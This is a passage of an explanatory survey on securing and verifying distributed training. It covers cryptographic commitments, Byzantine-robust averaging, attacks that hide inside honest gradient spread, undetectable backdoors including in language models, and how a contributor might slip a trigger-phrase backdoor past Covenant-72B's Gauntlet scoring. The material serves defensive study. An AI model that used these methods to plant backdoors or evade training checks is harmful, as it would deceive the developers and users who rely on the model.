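# Security and Verification of Distributed Training and Meta-Learning

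## Why is testing the finished model not enough?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model does well on examples. The biggest language models have many billions of parameters, and training one takes thousands of processors weeks or months. Some companies spread a single run over several data centres. Start-ups pool processors over the internet, and firms without hardware pay a provider to do the whole job. In all these arrangements, somebody relies on a model whose training they did not watch. Researchers who work on verifying training look for ways for that person to check what happened.

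Testing a model on delivery catches a bad model, but it is not enough when the trainer is dishonest. The reasons are both statistical and cryptographic.

### One training step, and the claim about a run

Training proceeds in steps. Each step takes the current parameters θ, the optimizer state s (running averages and counters that the update rule carries along) and a batch d of training data, and returns new parameters and a new state:

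(θ′, s′) = f(θ, s, d)

A simple version of f first computes the gradient g, the direction in which the model's error on d grows fastest. It then sets s′ = 0.9s + g and θ′ = θ − 0.01s′. Two runs with the same parameters and batch but different s will have different parameters after the next step. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters at one step, must therefore also include s so that training can resume exactly as it would have continued.

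A trainer who hands over the final parameters θ_T after T steps is claiming that the run began at a stated θ₀, used the batches d₁ to d_T in that order, followed f at every update, drew its random numbers from stated seeds, and produced θ_T. Seeds are short numbers from which a program generates all its apparent randomness, which covers the initial parameters, the shuffling of the data, and any noise that the training method adds. One of the attacks below requires control of only the seeds.

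In *OVIG*, a scheme for auditing outsourced training by Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), the client publishes a specification of this kind before the provider starts work. They also note that two honest runs of the same specification can end with slightly different parameters, because computers round their arithmetic and different processors add numbers in different orders. An honest claim therefore describes a narrow family of runs rather than a single run.

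### What passes between the machines

Distributed training spreads one training run over many machines, regardless of who owns them. Decentralised training is distributed training on machines that belong to independent parties who need not trust each other. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) makes a similar distinction for policymakers. It contrasts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres, with INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet with many contributors. The two kinds of training share many methods but offer different opportunities to cheat.

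In **data parallelism**, every machine holds the whole model and computes a gradient on its own share of the data. The machines exchange gradients, average them, and all apply the same update. Any participant can send a false gradient, which then affects every copy of the model unless the machines replace the plain average with a rule that resists outliers. Whoever computes the average can also alter it.

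**Pipeline parallelism** suits models too large for one machine. Each machine holds some of the layers, passes its intermediate results (activations) forward to the next machine, and passes gradients with respect to those activations back. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) describe in *SENTINEL* how a dishonest worker's corrupted message becomes the next machine's input, with no averaging in between. The error can then grow from layer to layer and cross a detection threshold only several stages later, at an honest worker's machine.

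Averaging gradients at every step needs very fast connections. In **low-communication training**, of which DiLoCo is the best-known method, each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its parameters. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often cut synchronisation by a factor of up to 500, and that the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes. Each message therefore covers many training steps that no other participant saw, and a dishonest participant needs to send fewer false messages.

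**Federated learning** uses similar exchanges, but its purpose is to keep data where it is. A server sends the model to phones or hospitals, which train it on their private records and send back only the updates. A participant can falsify its records or its update, and the server cannot inspect the records because they are meant to stay private. The participants also have to trust the server to average the updates correctly.

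In **decentralised reinforcement learning** the model writes completions (answers to prompts), a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Contributors can receive the model's parameters, generate completions on their own machines, and send back the text, sometimes with scores. A contributor could send text from a model that needs less compute, from an outdated checkpoint, or written to teach the model a particular habit. Whoever runs the scoring could misreport the scores.

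**Meta-learning** uses two loops. An inner loop adapts the system to one task from a handful of examples, called the support set. An outer loop measures how well the adaptation worked and improves the starting parameters, the update rule, or both. The outer loop passes parameters and rules to the inner loop and receives results back, often within one machine. Someone who supplies a support set can distort one adaptation, but someone who supplies the training tasks or runs the outer loop can distort all later ones. If the outer loop changes the update rule f during the run, the claim that "every update followed f" no longer specifies what the updates should have been unless it also covers how f changed.

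### Who would cheat, and for what

A dishonest participant among many controls only the messages from its own machine. A dishonest provider who runs the whole job controls the starting point, the order of the data, the rule, the seeds and the records of all of these. An outsider who supplies data can act only through that data, d.

Their aims also vary. Some want to degrade the model, as a competitor or a vandal might. Others want to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A third aim, perhaps the most common where strangers earn money for processor time, is to skip work and claim the payment anyway. Not every aim suits every attacker. The data supplier has no work to skip, and a provider gains little from a model so poor that the client refuses to pay. A participant in a decentralised run might have any of the three aims.

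Tests of the finished model are well suited to detecting sabotage, because a degraded model scores badly. Even for sabotage, though, the tests come after the training money has been spent, and they do not show who was responsible.

Skipped work is harder to detect. Su and colleagues study shortcuts that include dropping part of each batch, reusing old updates and computing at lower precision than agreed. A model trained with these shortcuts can still reach a plausible score, because the client outsourced the training and has no honestly trained copy to compare it with. They also built an attack that changed the model's predictions on chosen inputs while its overall benchmark results stayed almost the same.

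Testing can miss a backdoor partly because it covers only a sample of the possible inputs. If a client tries 10,000 random inputs and sees no misbehaviour, the client can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000 cause misbehaviour. That bound is useful for ordinary errors, but not for behaviour triggered by one particular 64-bit string, which a random string matches about once in 18 billion billion tries. A client could instead search for triggers or analyse the weights. Cryptographers have established whether such a search can work in general for some kinds of model.

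### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on data it held back and finds the accuracy acceptable. But the firm kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this as a service.

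In their definition, a backdoor is a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and outputs a key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one that runs in polynomial time) can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. With black-box access, the inspector can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the inspector has the complete description of the model, including every weight, and the training data.

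The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. In outline, the trainer adds a signature check beside the ordinary classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered models disagree, and seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help in making a new one. An inspector with white-box access could still notice the signature checker, because nothing in the construction hides it.

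For white-box access the results are narrower and stranger. The main one concerns Random Fourier Features, a method in which the first layer of the network is random and stays that way. The network computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where the vectors gᵢ come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the bᵢ are random shifts, and training touches only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer runs exactly this algorithm on exactly the client's data and tampers only with the draw of the gᵢ. They come instead from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a hidden relation to a secret vector: the product of each gᵢ with that vector lies close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the secret vector to an input therefore moves every cosine by half a period. All the features change sign at once, and so does the answer.

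An inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to spot the tampering. An efficient solution to it would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs). It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal along a few hidden coordinates in noisy data. In both cases the backdoor remains undetectable even if the trainer reveals the random numbers. Unlike in the signature version, however, the trigger is one fixed vector, so anyone who has a single altered input and its original can subtract the two and activate the backdoor at will.

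These theorems concern shallow networks with a frozen random layer, so they don't directly cover commercial language models. The 2022 paper left open whether such a backdoor would survive if training went on to adjust that layer. It did show that any network can be rewritten, at similar size and with one extra layer, so that further gradient descent changes nothing, including the backdoor's signature check, though a client would presumably question why fine-tuning had no effect. The result most applicable to verification is that a provider could prove it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model, if nobody checked where its random numbers came from.

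### What later work has added

Several groups have since brought the attack closer to models that people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to a broad class of networks and to language models. Its method relies on a form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains far too slow for practical use, and it requires the honest models to be obfuscated as well. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers under the sparse PCA assumption, but its proof compares the backdoored model with a slightly noisy copy of the clean model, not the clean model itself.

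Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found a gap in the 2022 result. In the Random Fourier Features construction, an adversary without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the key gives its holder no advantage. In their own backdoor, the key lets its holder find very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do. This backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, provided that the inputs are whole numbers and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. As in the Random Fourier Features construction, the trainer changes only the randomness of the first layer.

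This kind of undetectability holds however much computing power the inspector has, but the inspector may still do slightly better than guessing. The bound on that advantage is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the compression factor. For a layer that compresses its input a hundredfold, the bound is about one tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Carrying out such an attack evidently does not require specialised cryptographic software. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 construction with two standard numerical libraries for Python, and their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. Passing a set of standard tests is only weak evidence that no test could detect the backdoor. That broader claim still rests on the lattice assumption, which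 they did not try to reproduce.

The best defense so far has been to give up on detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none. It starts from an old technique for faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, pick a random u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels. The input to each of the three calls looks random, so all three are right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always correct, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

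When the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, their procedure picks two random points on a line through the input in question, queries the suspect model at both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer at the input. It repeats this and takes the median. This works because, even if the attacker has corrupted the model around that one input, an accurate model must be right at the majority of random points. Randomized smoothing, which the 2022 paper had considered, fails because it averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, and an attacker who expects this can corrupt the whole neighbourhood.

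The number of queries does not grow with the number n of input features, but in the basic version the errors grow by a factor of about n. Similar procedures exist for polynomials and for functions with a few dominant components, such as shallow decision trees. Each procedure assumes that the true answers follow a function of the relevant type and that the attacker cannot influence those answers. The correct answers for a language model do not obviously follow any of these types of function.

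Another approach judges each input as it arrives, without changing the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker picks a function, a trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker then alters the function at the trigger and at very few other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The game depends heavily on the trigger being random, since an attacker who could choose it would win too easily, and a real attacker may well choose it.

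All the undetectable backdoors so far come from someone who runs the training or edits the weights. An outsider who can only supply data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training method. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

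Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the argument. When the secret rule was easy, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance. But the theorem is about reconstructing a rule from known triggers, and a client who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no triggers to start from.

### Fixing the record: hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

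If testing the finished model is not enough, the client has to check the training run itself, using a record that the trainer cannot rewrite afterwards. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). The same data always produce the same hash, changing one character produces an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

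A trainer who publishes the hash of a file has made a commitment. The published value does not reveal the file, but the trainer cannot later produce a different file that matches. If an outsider might guess the contents, the trainer adds a long random string before hashing, since otherwise the outsider could hash each guess and compare it with the published value.

One hash over a whole dataset has a drawback, because checking a single batch would mean fetching everything. A Merkle tree avoids this. Take eight batches, d₁ to d₈, and a hash function H. The trainer hashes each batch to get h₁ to h₈, then hashes neighbouring pairs, and repeats until one value is left:

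- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and in the same way h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The trainer publishes only the root. If a verifier later asks for batch 3, the trainer sends d₃ along with h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The verifier hashes d₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, adds h₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the published root. This check takes three extra hashes, or 96 bytes. For about a million batches, it would take twenty hashes. The tree also fixes the order, because swapping batches 3 and 4 changes h₃₄ and everything above it. Checkpoints can go into a tree in the same way.

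A root shows that the trainer had settled on these batches when publishing it, but not that the trainer trained on them. To test that, someone has to compare parts of the committed record with the computation, for instance by rerunning those parts. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the provider commits first, and a random draw then decides which stretches of the run the auditors examine. The order matters because a provider who knew the draw in advance could do those stretches honestly and fake the rest.

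Commitments also help with the seeds. The trainer commits to a random string a, the client replies with a random string b, and the trainer then reveals a. They combine the two strings bit by bit to make the seed. Neither could choose their string in response to the other's, so the seed is random if at least one of them was honest. With a public rule for turning the seed into initial parameters, anyone can recompute those parameters and detect a doctored first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022, with several servers flipping coins together. They acknowledged that it protects only a client who knows exactly which algorithm to run and just lacks the machines. A provider hired for its expertise also chooses f, and a fair seed doesn't constrain that choice.

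## What can a dishonest machine do when machines average their updates?

A commitment stops a machine from changing its message later, but the message can be false from the start. In data parallelism, one false message can determine the average. Suppose four honest workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth worker sends −100. The average is −19.2, so the update moves the model far in the wrong direction.

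Computer scientists call a machine that may send anything, through fault or malice, a Byzantine worker. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one such worker can completely control any weighted average. If it knows what the others sent, it can pick a result U and compute the message that produces it. With n workers and equal weights, that message is nU minus the sum of the other messages. For example, if there are five workers and the other four messages sum to 4, the dishonest worker can make the average 5 by sending 21. The server usually doesn't know which worker is dishonest, so it can't ignore that worker's message.

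The standard remedy is to replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. The server can apply such a rule without seeing anyone's data or repeating the training.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A real update contains one number for each of the model's parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the workers' values for a parameter and keeps the middle one, which is 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean discards the same fixed share of values from the top and bottom, then averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97.

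Both rules need an honest majority. They add little computation, since the server only sorts n numbers per parameter, and the workers send no more data than before. The trimmed mean also requires knowing in advance an upper limit on the share of dishonest workers, because it has to trim at least that share from each end. Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits with 40 machines, two of which trained on wrong labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). With ordinary averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

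The proofs behind these rules give little assurance for large models, however. The theorem for the median requires the dishonest share, plus a term that grows with the ratio of parameters to machines, to stay below one half. This condition can be met only with more machines than parameters, and nobody trains a large neural network that way. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds that, under weak assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that is a factor of about 32,000. The rules may still work well in practice, but the evidence for that comes from experiments.

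Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n workers are dishonest and proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the squared distance from each update to every other update, adding up the squared differences over all parameters.
2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. The sum is that update's score.
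3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the rest.

In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each value's score covers its two nearest neighbours. Each 1.0 scores 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and −100 scores more than 20,000, so Krum picks a 1.0.

The server must ignore the distant updates, because if it counted distances to all of them, two dishonest workers could cooperate to defeat it. One would send an extreme value that moves the group's centre far away, and the other would send exactly that centre and have its update chosen. The server could instead look for the most tightly packed group of n − f updates, but the number of groups to try grows exponentially with n.

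Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most 18 dishonest workers out of 40. The server must compare every pair of updates across all parameters, so 20 workers require 190 comparisons and 1,000 workers require 499,500. Krum also discards every update but one, so a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adjusts that variant to tolerate any dishonest minority.

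A rule can be said to tolerate dishonest workers even when its guarantee permits a large error. For a similarly adjusted Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the spread among the honest updates, where f of the n workers are dishonest. With 50 workers, that factor is 8 if ten are dishonest and 78 if 24 are.

### Lies inside the honest spread

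Honest updates differ from one another because each worker computes on different examples, and an attacker can hide in that variation. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two dishonest workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so a server that uses the median moves the model the wrong way even though it discards both dishonest values.

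Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) developed a more general attack in *A Little Is Enough*. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and every dishonest worker sends μ + zσ. If z is small enough, a few honest workers will by chance have sent values beyond μ + zσ. These workers and the attacker's together form a majority, so the median is the attacker's value.

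With 24 dishonest workers out of 50, two such honest workers are enough, and Baruch and colleagues calculated that z could be as high as 1.75. Their formula counts all 50 workers; counting only the 26 honest ones gives about 1.4. The attacker doesn't have to see the honest messages when all the workers draw their data from the same source, because the dishonest workers can estimate μ and σ from their own data.

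The same message also gets past Krum. Two honest updates with d parameters each contain random noise, so the squared distance between them is roughly 2dσ². An update shifted by zσ from the honest mean in every parameter, with no noise of its own, has a squared distance of only about (1 + z²)dσ² from each honest update. When z is below 1, the planted update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so it looks more typical than they do.

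In the experiments, when 20% of the workers were dishonest, they reduced the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. The same share of workers could also plant backdoors in two classifiers without hurting their accuracy. To do this, the attacker searched within the undetectable range for parameters that gave the desired answer on the trigger and otherwise changed as little as possible. The networks were small, but the argument about distances gets stronger with more parameters, because the random noise in honest updates then averages out to a more predictable distance.

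A small shift can also build up over time. Suppose honest noise moves the model by about 1 unit per round in a random direction, while an attacker moves it by 0.1 in the same direction every round. Random moves partly cancel, so after 100 rounds the noise and the attack have each moved the model about 10 units. After 10,000 rounds, the noise has moved it about 100 units and the attack 1,000. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy et al., 2020) proved that attacks coordinated over time in this way defeat any method that judges each round on its own.

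The proposed remedy is for each worker to send its momentum, a running average of its own gradients. With a weight of 0.9 on the past average and 0.1 on the new gradient, the spread between honest workers shrinks to about 23% of its original size, while a constant shift stays the same size. A shift of half a standard deviation, which nobody would have noticed before, therefore becomes a shift of more than two standard deviations.

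They also proposed centered clipping. Before averaging, the server picks a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and moves any update that is further than a set radius from that point back to the radius. With a reference of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, the −100 in the example counts as 0.5, and the average is 0.9. However, the server sends the reference point to every worker, including the dishonest ones. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that uses it to get around the clipping.

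### When honest workers disagree

So far the honest workers have all drawn their data from the same source. In federated learning, each has only its own records. Suppose four hospitals have never seen a rare disease and a fifth has many cases. For a parameter that matters only for this disease, the first four send 0 and the fifth sends 5. The mean is 1 and the median is 0, so the robust rule discards the only useful update. The server can't tell from the updates alone whether the fifth hospital is dishonest or has unusual data. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the same problem for unbalanced data. If most examples belong to one class, the median gradient will probably reflect that class and not the others.

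This helps hide backdoors. Baruch and colleagues describe a 2018 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which a dishonest participant trains its copy of the model to contain the backdoor, with a penalty that keeps the parameters close to the original. The attack needs only a few dishonest participants, and they don't have to know anyone else's data. Baruch and colleagues argue that it depends on the variety of federated data and would not work where all workers draw from one source, so they designed their own attack.

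Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Laboratory attacks often give the attacker a fifth of the workers or more, which would be at least 200,000 phones in a system with a million. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that production federated systems were much harder to poison than laboratory tests had suggested, since a realistic attacker would control a tiny share of the devices and simple defences would then be enough. Their study was about attacks that make the model worse overall, and a backdoor can succeed with less influence. Their argument also depends on a large number of devices, so it doesn't carry over to open training runs for language models, which may have about twenty contributors per round. An attacker would need only four of them to control a fifth.

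### Robust averaging for language models

In theory, rules called strong robust aggregators do better than the median. They repeatedly filter out the most deviant updates until they reach an error bound that does not grow with the number of parameters. This requires finding the directions in which the updates vary most, which takes too much computation with billions of parameters. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) report in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* that several such rules therefore miss their theoretical guarantee on language models. They regard RandEigen, which checks the updates along randomly chosen directions, as the best rule that achieves the guarantee in practice.

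They then showed how to get watermarks past RandEigen. Watermarks are statistical patterns in generated text that leave a detectable trace in any model trained on that text. A company that contributes data to federated fine-tuning might want such a trace so that it can later prove that somebody used the model against the agreed terms. A dishonest server would want to remove the trace, and RandEigen left none of the existing watermarks they tried reliably detectable.

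CamoMark, a watermarking method, keeps the watermarked text but adjusts its numerical representation inside the model until the resulting gradient resembles an ordinary one. The deviation in each round is small but always in the same direction. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on instruction data, the watermark was detectable when it covered 3.3% of the data, with a p-value of 0.018 (the chance of finding a trace at least this strong in a model not trained on the watermarked text). At 13.3%, the p-value was about 5 in 100 billion.

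In this study, the client with the hidden signal is the honest party and the server is the attacker. But a client planting a backdoor would face the same filter, so the result suggests that robust averaging may be a weak defence against backdoors. It does not prove this, because a backdoor has to change what the model writes when the trigger appears, and that might require a larger deviation than a faint statistical pattern does.

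### Averaging updates that nobody may see

All of these rules inspect individual updates. In federated learning this conflicts with privacy, because an update can reveal a lot about the records used to compute it. Secure aggregation protects privacy by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

Three clients have the values 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. The first and second clients share 7, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share −4. The first client sends 1.0 + 7 + 12 = 20.0, the second sends 1.1 − 7 − 4 = −9.9, and the third sends 0.9 − 12 + 4 = −7.1. The secret numbers cancel, so the messages add up to 3.0, the sum of the original values. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size, so every masked message looks like a random number.

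If the third client's true value is −100, the sum becomes −97.9. The server can detect that something is wrong but not which client caused it. It can't compute a median or run Krum, because the masks hide the distances between updates. A subtle shift would not stand out in the sum.

Centered clipping is one proposed way to have both, and *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* notes that it is compatible with secure aggregation. Clipping involves only one client's update and the public reference point, so the server never has to compare clients with each other. Each client can clip its own update, mask it and send it. But a dishonest client would skip the clipping, so each client would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden update lies within the allowed radius and reveals nothing else about it. Even then, clipping only limits how far each client can push the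 average, and a dishonest client can still make small, steady pushes within that limit.

Another option is to let the server see averages of small groups, but not individual updates. The server could split 100 clients into ten groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the ten averages. However, five dishonest clients in five different groups would be enough to corrupt half of the averages. Smaller groups would resist more attackers but protect privacy less. Researchers are still trying to combine robustness with privacy. *Giskard* (2026), for example, proposes an aggregation method with both properties for large decentralised networks.

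### Covenant-72B

Contributors to open training runs publish their updates, rather than keeping them private, so that others can check them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the main current example, a language model with 72 billion parameters that contributors trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Earlier runs such as INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants, whereas anyone with the hardware could join this one through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in crypto tokens for AI work. The hardware was still a barrier, since each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. At least 70 contributors took part during the run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 in each round's update.

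Each contributor held the whole model, so robust averaging was at least an option. It is not an option in a pipeline, and *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack from a single pipeline stage.

In every round, a contributor trained alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then compressed the total change in its parameters. It sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 parameters, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed at 32 bits per number, about 146 times less. The contributor multiplied whatever it did not send by 0.95 and added it to the next round's change, so small but persistent changes eventually got through. Communication took only about 70 seconds per round. Rahman (2026) uses this result in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute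 Governance?* to estimate whether developers could escape regulation by scattering their hardware.

This compression rules out some of the defences above. Each contributor sends fewer than 2% of the values in a block and treats the rest as zero. The median at any position is therefore zero unless more than half of the contributors happen to send a value there, so a model updated with medians would hardly learn. Covenant-72B instead used an ordinary average. It scaled the contributions relative to their median size, so that nobody could dominate by sending huge numbers, and used a scoring system called Gauntlet to decide whose contributions to include.

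Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet for an earlier run with 1.2 billion parameters. A machine called a validator takes the current model θ and a random batch of text D, and measures how much a contribution Δ reduces the model's loss L (its prediction error):

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

The factor β makes the trial step smaller than the real one, because a single contribution is noisier than the average. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare, and the validator has time to test only a few contributors per round, so it ranks those it has tested and feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

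Contributors can see and copy each other's updates, so one can score well without doing any work. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own data. The validator checks whether the contributor's update improves the model more on that data than on other text, as it should if the contributor trained on it. Copied work fails this test over time. Other checks, which take less compute, test whether the contributor submitted on time and whether its model still matches the validator's.

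In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator multiplied each rating by the result of the assigned-data check, subtracted the lowest score in the group, and paid contributors in proportion to the square of the remainder. A contributor with 10 points after the subtraction would earn ten times as much as ten contributors with 1 point each combined. The squaring was meant to stop people from splitting their hardware among many fake identities. Only updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors entered the average.

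Gauntlet seems well designed against laziness and crude sabotage, but it could miss a subtle backdoor. A contributor could train properly on the assigned data and also on a few hundred documents that teach the model to respond to a secret phrase. This contribution would reduce the loss on ordinary text, help most on the assigned data and have a normal size, so it could pass every check. The validator's random batches almost certainly don't contain the phrase, so the score wouldn't reveal the backdoor. A test of the finished model would miss it for the same reason.

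The contributor in this example may not have broken a rule, because Lidin and colleagues (2025) want contributors to compete and improve on the standard recipe, and they mention using more data than the recipe specifies as one way to do so. They also acknowledge that malicious behaviour may go undetected and that a single bad contribution can enter the average before the contributor's rating falls.

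The likelihood that such an attack would succeed is hard to estimate. One contributor supplied about 6% of the update in an average round, and the other contributions and later training might remove the backdoor. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model that Meta released in 2023, but such scores don't establish whether an attack would succeed. To exclude extra training data, the validator would have to prescribe the training recipe exactly and repeat some of the contributors' training steps, and contributors would lose the freedom to improve the recipe.

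## What changes when machines hold different layers or send only text?

Gauntlet, the scoring system of Covenant-72B, requires a complete update from every contributor. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few layers, so it never produces a complete update. In decentralised reinforcement learning, many machines send text instead of updates. Attackers can exploit each arrangement in different ways, so each needs its own checks.

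### Errors travel down a pipeline

Suppose a model has 16 stages. If only one machine holds stage 5, stage 6 has nothing to compare the incoming activations with. If eight machines hold copies of stage 5, they still work on different texts, so their activations differ even when all eight are honest. Stage 6 needs the activations for one particular text, so an average over eight texts is useless. The eight machines do average the gradients for their shared parameters, and robust averaging can protect that exchange, but not the activations.

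An error also changes as it passes through later stages. Suppose each stage multiplies any deviation in its input by 1.5, and a monitor raises an alarm when a stage's output is more than 3 units from normal. If a dishonest machine at stage 2 adds an error of 1 to its output, the error grows to 1.5 after stage 3, 2.25 after stage 4 and about 3.4 after stage 5. The monitor therefore raises the alarm at stage 5, even though that stage's operator did everything correctly.

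An attacker can falsify either the activations sent forward or the gradients sent back. Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, give two reasons why false activations can do more damage. Activations are much larger numbers, so there is more room to distort them. A false activation also corrupts the computation of every later stage and then the gradients of all stages, while a false gradient affects only the earlier stages. In one of their tests without any defence, workers who sent zeros in place of activations raised a small model's loss from 3.82 to 11.76, about the same as the loss of a model that treats every token in its vocabulary as equally likely.

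A second machine could repeat every computation. This would catch every attack, but by one estimate it halves training speed, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483. Occasional random checks take less computation, but some attacks ruin a run within a few steps, before a check is likely to detect them.

### How SENTINEL looks for abnormal messages

Dolatabadi and colleagues' method, SENTINEL, checks whether messages look normal instead of repeating the computation. Every message between stages passes through a trusted machine called a verifier. A verifier doesn't need a graphics processor and rents for about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

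For each stage, the verifier keeps a moving average m of the activations h:

m_t = 0.9 · m_{t−1} + 0.1 · (mean of h over the stage's workers at step t)

Both m and h are long lists of numbers. If one entry of m is 2.0 and the workers' mean for that entry is now 3.0, the entry becomes 2.1. One odd batch therefore hardly moves the baseline, which still follows slow changes during training. A second moving average does the same for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. This memory of past steps proved essential. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages with the current mean alone, attackers who re-sent old activations drove the loss up to 6.25. With the moving average, the loss ended at 3.83.

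The verifier measures the distance between each new message and the baseline in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between their entries
- the squared distance after rescaling both lists to the same mean and spread
- the share of entries that have opposite signs
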